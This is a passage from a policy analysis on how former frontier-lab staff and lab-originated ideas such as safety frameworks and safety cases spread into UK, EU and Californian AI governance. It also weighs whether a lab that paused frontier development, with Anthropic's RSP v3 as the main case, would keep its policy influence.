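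Independent experts drafted the code after receiving comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who had sat with Christiano on the British advisory board, chaired one of the groups that worked on the safety chapter. His vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the British institute. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of another group. At least one drafter had worked at a lab. Alexander Zacherl was at DeepMind before he joined the British institute.

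The idea therefore probably reached Brussels partly through people, most of them from universities, think tanks and the British government. By then it was also in several published company policies and a public international commitment. Zacherl may have carried it, given his background, but he was one of about a dozen chairs and vice-chairs, and the record doesn't show which contributions were his.

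California's version came two months later, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't set the framework's thresholds or require anyone to pause.

Scott Wiener, the lawyer and state senator who wrote SB 53, is very probably the senator in METR's footnote, because he introduced an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023. If so, the idea reached Sacramento at about the same time as London, before the American or British testing institutes existed. Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes, and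 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court. Li had spent some time at Google's cloud business, but none of the three came to the job from a frontier lab.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left the company in 2024, wrote to California's political leaders in support of it. Neither held a government post, and the bill did not become law. Anthropic, whose suggestions had led to some of the bill's amendments, concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and a year later openly endorsed SB 53.

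| Step | People known to have worked on it | Lab alumni among them |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' framework, 2023 | Christiano, Karnofsky, Chris Painter | Christiano (OpenAI) |
| British request and guide, 2023 | Donelan, unnamed officials, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | None confirmed; Christiano was an adviser at the time |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and Korean officials, the companies, Irving | Irving (Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind) |
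| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Bengio, Rajkumar, Anderljung, Zacherl and others | Zacherl (DeepMind) |
| SB 53, 2025 | Wiener, Li, Chayes, Cuéllar | None known in a leading role |

If the idea had spread mainly through former lab staff, one would expect it to have become law first in Britain, where they held the most senior posts. Britain has no such law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the government planned a bill to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. More than two years after Seoul, no bill had followed. This is a poor test of Irving and Leung's influence, because they did not control the legislative timetable and a new government had other priorities. But it does show that people in technical posts can do little to advance an idea when ministers don't want to legislate.

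Governments also copy each other, as they did with testing institutes. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such a body, or something similar, within a year of the British announcement. They describe the first American and Japanese institutes as heavily influenced by the process that led to the Bletchley summit, an influence that did not require lab staff to join the Japanese government.

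### Safety cases

Safety cases, the structured arguments that Irving's team worked on, came by contrast from engineering rather than from a lab. Engineers have written them for decades. British regulators require them for nuclear plants and began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to give reasons for believing that the system is safe and evidence for each reason. Critics can then challenge any weak step. When a tester instead looks for dangerous abilities and finds none, the model may be safe or the tester may have missed something. The labs had noticed this problem too. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that its higher safety levels might require "affirmative evidence of a model's safety", which it thought was generally impossible to provide at the time.

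Irving's own contribution is clear, since he helped start the institute's safety case team. He researched loss of control and tried to work out which arguments could hold at each level of ability, from models too weak to do severe harm to models strong enough for misalignment to be a worry.

Irving wasn't the only source of expertise on safety cases, though. John McDermid, a safety engineering professor at the University of York, had been on the same expert panel as Christiano in 2023, so the government already knew someone who understood the older tradition of safety cases. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published a long paper on safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024, a month before Irving started. GovAI also had expertise, and it worked with the institute on safety cases in 2024. A British institute looking for ways to argue that a dangerous technology is safe would probably have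 come across safety cases sooner or later.

We can document that a lab alumnus promoted the idea inside government, but it wasn't his lab's idea. Someone who looked only at his CV and the institute's research agenda might have concluded that DeepMind was exporting its methods.

Debate between AI systems, which Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in their 2018 OpenAI paper, comes closer to passing the test. Irving, the paper's lead author, held a senior government post by 2025, when he and three colleagues at the institute published a sketch of a safety case that relied on debate. Other researchers could have picked up the method from the 2018 paper, but a government institute would have been much less likely to work on it without him.

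Even this idea isn't really OpenAI's. Irving took it from OpenAI to DeepMind and then into government, while Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, which set its own direction. The idea has also affected which research the government does and funds, which is quite different from affecting what labs are required to do.

### Irving's lab blinders

Irving's early belief that most safety research belonged inside the labs did travel with him into government, but he gave it up while he was there. He has since explained how a sensible person comes to believe it. Some research does go more smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the inner workings of the newest models or training on a very large scale. People at a lab specialise in that work and come to think of it as the important part of the field, and "a dose of groupthink" and shared tastes strengthen that view. His later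 decision to start a nonprofit fits this account, so he was not just being polite on leaving a job.

This is about as close as the public record comes to an example of cultural capture, and of it wearing off. Irving arrived with a belief that serious research belonged in the labs, rather than a wish to help DeepMind. If he had kept that belief as the institute's research director, he would have had less reason to build up its own research, and the institute would have depended more on what the companies chose to study. Instead, it expanded its research on AI control and alignment while he was there.

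Irving changed his mind within two years, whereas the SEC accountants' blind spot about their former firms took three to five years to fade. Irving may be more self-critical than most people, or the institute may have been a good place to meet researchers who disagreed with the labs. He is also only one person, and other lab alumni may have kept their blinders on without noticing. His phrase for the problem was slightly tongue-in-cheek, since he introduced it with the word "uncharitably".

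His reasons for going into government were criticisms of the labs that he brought with him from his time there, and they didn't change. An official can leave industry with both its habits and complaints about it, and his complaints lasted longer than the habits.

### Dean Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball proposed private regulators before he worked for either the White House or a lab. He set out the proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which he wrote alone while holding posts at Fathom, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation.

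Ball proposed that government authorise several private bodies to oversee frontier AI companies. Joining one would be voluntary. The body would check that the company met a heightened standard of care, and in return the company would be protected from lawsuits when customers misused its models. The protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law. The bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and how they checked compliance, and Ball included safeguards to keep them from competing to be the most lenient.

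He also argued that rules should apply to companies rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and some legal thresholds based on how much computing power went into a model had already missed the first "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training.

Ball published the paper proposing this scheme more than a year before OpenAI hired him, so OpenAI didn't pay him to come up with it. With Ball at OpenAI in 2026, the paper could look like lobbying, because protection from lawsuits is worth a lot to a company with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI may have liked the idea, and that may even be one reason it wanted to hire him.

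It is harder to say whether the idea owes anything to the labs. *Regulatory Markets*, the 2023 proposal for licensed private regulators, has two authors, one of whom is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Ball thanked Clark in his acknowledgements, along with Miles Brundage, Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, who had all worked at OpenAI. He wrote that a single conversation had sometimes been enough to get him started. These people exchange ideas about AI policy at conferences and over dinner, so it may not be possible to identify who had an idea first.

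Ball then had an excellent chance to carry his idea into government, because he helped write the White House's AI Action Plan. The plan did not propose private regulators with a shield against lawsuits. Many people write a plan like that, and it has to satisfy the president. Ball's scheme would also need a new statute, which a White House office can't pass. In 2025, Fathom backed a California bill that would have set up something similar, but the legislature didn't pass it that year.

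## Would the influence survive if the company left the frontier?

A company that stopped building frontier models would probably lose most of the influence it has through former staff within a few years. Ideas already written into law would last longer, whether or not the company's alumni stayed in government. No frontier lab is known to have stopped by choice, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the labs' own reasons for continuing, a few people's careers, and what happened to one policy after the company that wrote it changed its mind.

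### Anthropic's reasons for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that it needs to work on frontier models, but at first its reasons concerned research rather than policy. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four:

- The most serious dangers might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities.
- Some safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, work only on large models.
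- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models get larger.
- If future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic added that paying to use another company's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers who want to retrain a model or study its inner workings have to develop it themselves.

Only the last reason has much to do with governments. The company wrote that if safety turned out to be nearly impossible to achieve, its role would be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AIs. On this view, a company without large models couldn't gather that evidence, though it could still repeat evidence that others gathered.

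By February 2026 Anthropic was making the claim about policy directly. In its first Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its own models, it wrote that developing some of the world's most capable models gave it credibility on AI "beyond what we would have (and deserve) otherwise". With the word "deserve", Anthropic was claiming that a company away from the frontier would know less and that officials would listen to it less.

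The company also argued that a frontier lab can try out safeguards under competition and make them cheaper, and that policymakers are more likely to require a practice once they can see it is practical. Without that experience, it wrote, "we would simply be theorizing". It cited years of advice on export controls, its analysis of California's SB 1047 and its support for SB 53 as examples of informing policymakers. These examples show that Anthropic gave advice, but they don't show that officials listened because of its models, and a university could have sent California a similar analysis.

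Anthropic qualified the argument by saying that it didn't want to preserve its position "at all costs" and could do good in other ways. It also conceded that its models might help other developers catch up, for example by training their own models on its models' answers, and might draw more investment into the whole industry. It called these effects difficult to quantify and didn't measure its policy influence either, so the Risk Report doesn't show whether the effects matter more than the influence.

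### The pledge to pause

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same month. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay its models in only two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
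- **Its competitors are careful.** Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

A model counts as highly capable if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Neither promise covers the case at issue in the debate over unilateral pauses, where a developer has close rivals that are less careful.

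Anthropic left that situation out because, it argued, a lone pause would hand the lead to the least careful companies, while the more careful ones fell behind and could do less useful work on safety. The new policy also formally accepts influence on government as a reason for not pausing. If Anthropic goes ahead despite high risks across the industry, partly on the grounds that rivals' models are risky too, it must describe the benefits of staying at the frontier, including its ability to contribute to policy.

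Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who put it more bluntly to Time, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the change at Anthropic, had worked with METR on the original idea. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that the old pledge was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop development, so its staff felt great pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it, but he didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions.

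The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund of GovAI point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to cases in which a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

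Even so, the company hadn't corrected the impression that the pledge was binding. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one critic recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, as writing that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in it. Anthropic therefore lost some trust among people who care about AI safety by making a change it justified partly as a way to keep its influence.

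### Does frontier standing bring influence?

Companies at the frontier get more attention from governments. When Rishi Sunak met AI developers in Downing Street in 2023, his guests were the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer that had stopped building frontier models a year earlier might still have received an invitation, but its claim to one would have been weaker.

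Frontier models can also give the government a reason to influence the company that makes them. After the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, the company soon had meetings arranged with the department, the CIA and the president's science adviser, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. A company with weaker models would have had no reason to be there. But at least some of the meetings were meant to get Anthropic to follow an executive order on cyber security, which officials were accusing it of not taking seriously. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of one of the models.

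Anthropic's own review of its record is mixed too. When it announced the new policy in February, the company counted as successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the EU had begun to require something like them. It also wrote that government action on safety had been slow, and that the subject had yet to gain "meaningful traction" at the federal level. Anthropic had been at or near the frontier throughout that period, so its position there wasn't enough to move Washington. That position may still have been necessary, but nobody can test how those years would have gone without it.

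Critics of the argument for staying also think a pause could be influential. Williams and Freund write that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed others to act. A company that gives up revenue to make a point is more convincing than one that publicly reports that the risks are too high and then releases the model anyway.

Karnofsky doubts that pausing to raise the alarm would work at present because of what he calls a "grey zone", in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks governments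 would mostly see a pause in those conditions as "crying wolf", and some companies just behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity. But he accepts that such a pause could one day be the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. If a company can draw the world's attention only once by stopping, it would want to stop when officials could see the danger and act. But it might wait for such a moment indefinitely.

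One LessWrong commenter argued that a company shouldn't treat the political climate as given, because developers help create it. The commenter said developers should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Another pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stand to make money when the company goes public. Staying at the frontier is also what the company's investors would want. That doesn't refute the case for staying, but it is a reason to look for support from people who wouldn't profit from it.

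### What a paused company would leave behind

A developer that paused would still have former employees in government and some of its ideas in official policy, and officials would remember what they had learned from it. One reply to the case for staying at the frontier is that this remaining influence would be enough. That depends on how the influence works, because influence through job offers, friendships and ideas lasts under different conditions.

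The influence that comes from officials hoping for a later job at the company would probably fade first, because it depends on the company being an attractive employer. American patent examiners were more than twice as lenient towards their future employers in years of strong job growth as in weak ones. A lab that had stopped building frontier models would probably hire fewer people, and any shares it offered as part of its pay would be less attractive. Officials who wanted to work on the most capable models would look to its rivals, which would gain whatever influence comes from that hope.

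A company that paused frontier development might not lose much influence, since nobody has shown that officials' hopes of being hired by a lab affect the work of UK AISI or CAISI. Some officials might prefer an employer that had paused. Resolution, the nonprofit Geoffrey Irving co-founded, has attracted several of UK AISI's alignment researchers without building any frontier models.

A lab benefits from a personal tie to a government institute only while both people stay where they are. Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about a quarter of their revenue as soon as the senator left office, although they knew as much about policy as before. A paused lab could also lose a tie if one of its safety researchers left for a competitor. An old colleague in government might still call the researcher, but the competitor would get the benefit.

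Ties to a leading lab can also be a burden, as they were for Collin Burns if the reports about his removal from CAISI are right. The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its AI, and would have had less reason to do so if it didn't need the company's models. If Anthropic had been well behind its rivals, Burns might have kept the job, but he would also have been less useful to Anthropic there because CAISI would have had fewer decisions to make about its models.

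### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, ten former employees of a lab hold government posts when it pauses. If a quarter of those remaining leave each year and nobody else joins from the lab, about four will be left after three years (10 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

The result depends heavily on how many leave and whether the pause leads more people to join government. Every case in the table starts with ten alumni.

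| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter leave each year, nobody joins | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| A tenth leave each year, nobody joins | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Half leave each year, nobody joins | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| A quarter leave each year, five join at the end of the first year | 12.5 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| A quarter leave each year, two join at the end of every year | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.8 |

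No public source gives the rate at which lab alumni leave the institutes. As a rough comparison, 64% of American bank regulators who started in 2008 were still in banking regulation three years later, equivalent to about 14% leaving each year. At that rate, six or seven of the ten alumni would remain after three years. Turnover was faster at the top of the British institute, where Irving and Jade Leung both gave up their main posts within about three years.

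Alumni would leave government even if their old lab kept building, so the loss caused by a pause is the replacements who would otherwise have come, not everyone who leaves. If the lab would have sent enough new people to keep ten alumni in government, a pause with no new arrivals would leave about six fewer after three years. The government might fill those six posts from rival labs. It would still have ten lab alumni, but most of them would know the companies that had kept building.

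A pause could also release staff, because the company would need fewer people to train models. Some who supported the decision might want to persuade governments to impose the same restraint on other companies, and UK AISI would probably welcome them. But rival labs would be recruiting too, and could pay many times what the institute does. Any burst of arrivals would happen only once, so the number in the fourth row falls from 12.5 to seven in two years.

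The American impartiality rule would restrict people who arrived this way less than other former lab staff. A tester from a lab that had stopped releasing models would rarely need to recuse themselves and, after selling any shares, could work on every other lab's new models.

A simple count leaves out seniority. One chief scientist who decides what an institute studies may have more influence than nine junior testers, so losing one person could matter more than the difference between any two rows.

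### Ideas last, but someone has to keep them up

Ideas can stay influential after the people who promoted them leave their jobs. The best evidence is frontier safety frameworks, which companies were still legally required to have after Anthropic gave up its own pledge to pause. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic did, and describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

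Anthropic's policy change is a good test of whether an idea can outlast a company's support for it, but a poor test of whether the company's influence would survive a pause, because Anthropic was still at the frontier when it made the change. The change came only months after California and the EU had adopted their versions.

The pledge to pause was also the part with the least legal protection. SB 53 leaves the contents of a framework to the developer, and the EU's Code of Practice, which includes a commitment to halt, is voluntary. Karnofsky wrote that he hadn't seen lawmakers come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing. If they do, the law will still require frameworks, but those frameworks will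 contain weaker commitments.

New ideas are harder to spread from outside the frontier. Karnofsky reports that policymakers care a lot about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry down, so practices that developers already follow are much easier to require. A paused company could no longer demonstrate that feasibility through its own work. It could still publish proposals, as Anthropic (2026) did in June with a framework that would require frontier developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks. Officials can read these without knowing anyone at the company. But a rival could object that the company didn't know what the tests would cost a business that was still competing, and that objection would get stronger every year.

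Several organizations contributed to the spread of safety frameworks. ARC Evals developed the idea without building any frontier models, Anthropic tried it first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. If Anthropic had paused in 2023, one of the others might have adopted a framework anyway, perhaps later or in a weaker form. A safety-minded developer considering leaving the frontier has to judge whether any remaining rival would be willing to adopt new safety practices first.

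### What former staff cannot replace

Former staff can't give an institute a new model to test. UK AISI and CAISI get early access to models because labs choose to grant it, and a lab that has stopped building has no new ones to offer. If the lab that paused was also the most willing to cooperate, the institutes would lose more than one lab's share of their work. They would also have less to compare the remaining models with. Comparing two labs' safeguards lets a tester tell a minister that a better protection exists and that a competitor already uses it.

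The paused lab would also lose its bargaining power over texts such as the Seoul commitments, since governments would have less need of its signature. Former employees in government could not replace that bargaining power, because they cannot refuse to sign on the lab's behalf.

Alumni also lack first-hand knowledge of what the company has built since they left. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model for coding and generating data, had seen a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and had no plans to release the model. Someone who left Anthropic in 2025 for a government institute would have no direct experience of that model, and would depend on the company's account or on whatever tests it allowed.

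Knowledge of a company's policies goes out of date almost as quickly. The changelog for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists seven revisions between March 2025 and July 2026. An employee who left at the end of 2024 would remember a policy with a pledge that the company has since dropped. Published reports help, but they lag behind events. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August report covered events only up to 15 July, which he said now seemed "quite a while".

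People in government can partly make up for this, because institute staff learn from every model they test, including those from labs that carry on after the company pauses. Irving left DeepMind in 2023, but by 2026 he had spent two years advising teams that tested several labs' unreleased models. He probably knew more about frontier AI in general than most people at a lab that had stopped building.

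A company can also buy influence that its alumni can't replace. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, an advocacy group (Anthropic, 2026). A paused lab could keep donating for a while from savings or sales of older models, but its income would probably fall as customers moved to better models.

### Whose influence would be left?

Paul Christiano's career suggests that a person can keep their standing without a frontier employer. He became head of AI safety at the US institute three years after leaving OpenAI, and came from a nonprofit. However, the nonprofit had tested frontier models, so he hadn't lost touch with the frontier, and OpenAI was still a frontier company. His appointment is evidence that an expert can have influence independently of a former employer, but not that the employer keeps its influence through him.

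In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that a global, long-lasting and enforced pause on frontier AI, including some computing hardware, could reduce risk significantly if the world were united behind it. He thought that a pause on large training runs in the West alone, without one on new hardware, would have "more ambiguous" effects. If a company paused and expected its allies in government to press for a national pause, an official with these views might want an international agreement first.

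Former employees may also hold opinions that the company has abandoned. Since February 2026, Anthropic's official position has been that a developer shouldn't commit itself to pausing alone while less careful rivals continue. If the company changed its mind and paused in 2028, staff who had moved into government in 2026 might still hold that view and tell ministers, in good faith, that the pause was a mistake. People who had left because they thought Anthropic was moving too fast might support the pause, but they would have supported one anyway.

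The company would have little control over either group. Anthropic says in its policy that it won't use contracts to stop former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Officials also owe their loyalty to the government. A paused company would probably want strict limits on the rivals that had overtaken it, but a minister might think it more urgent to keep those rivals investing in the country, and could ask the company's former employees to help.
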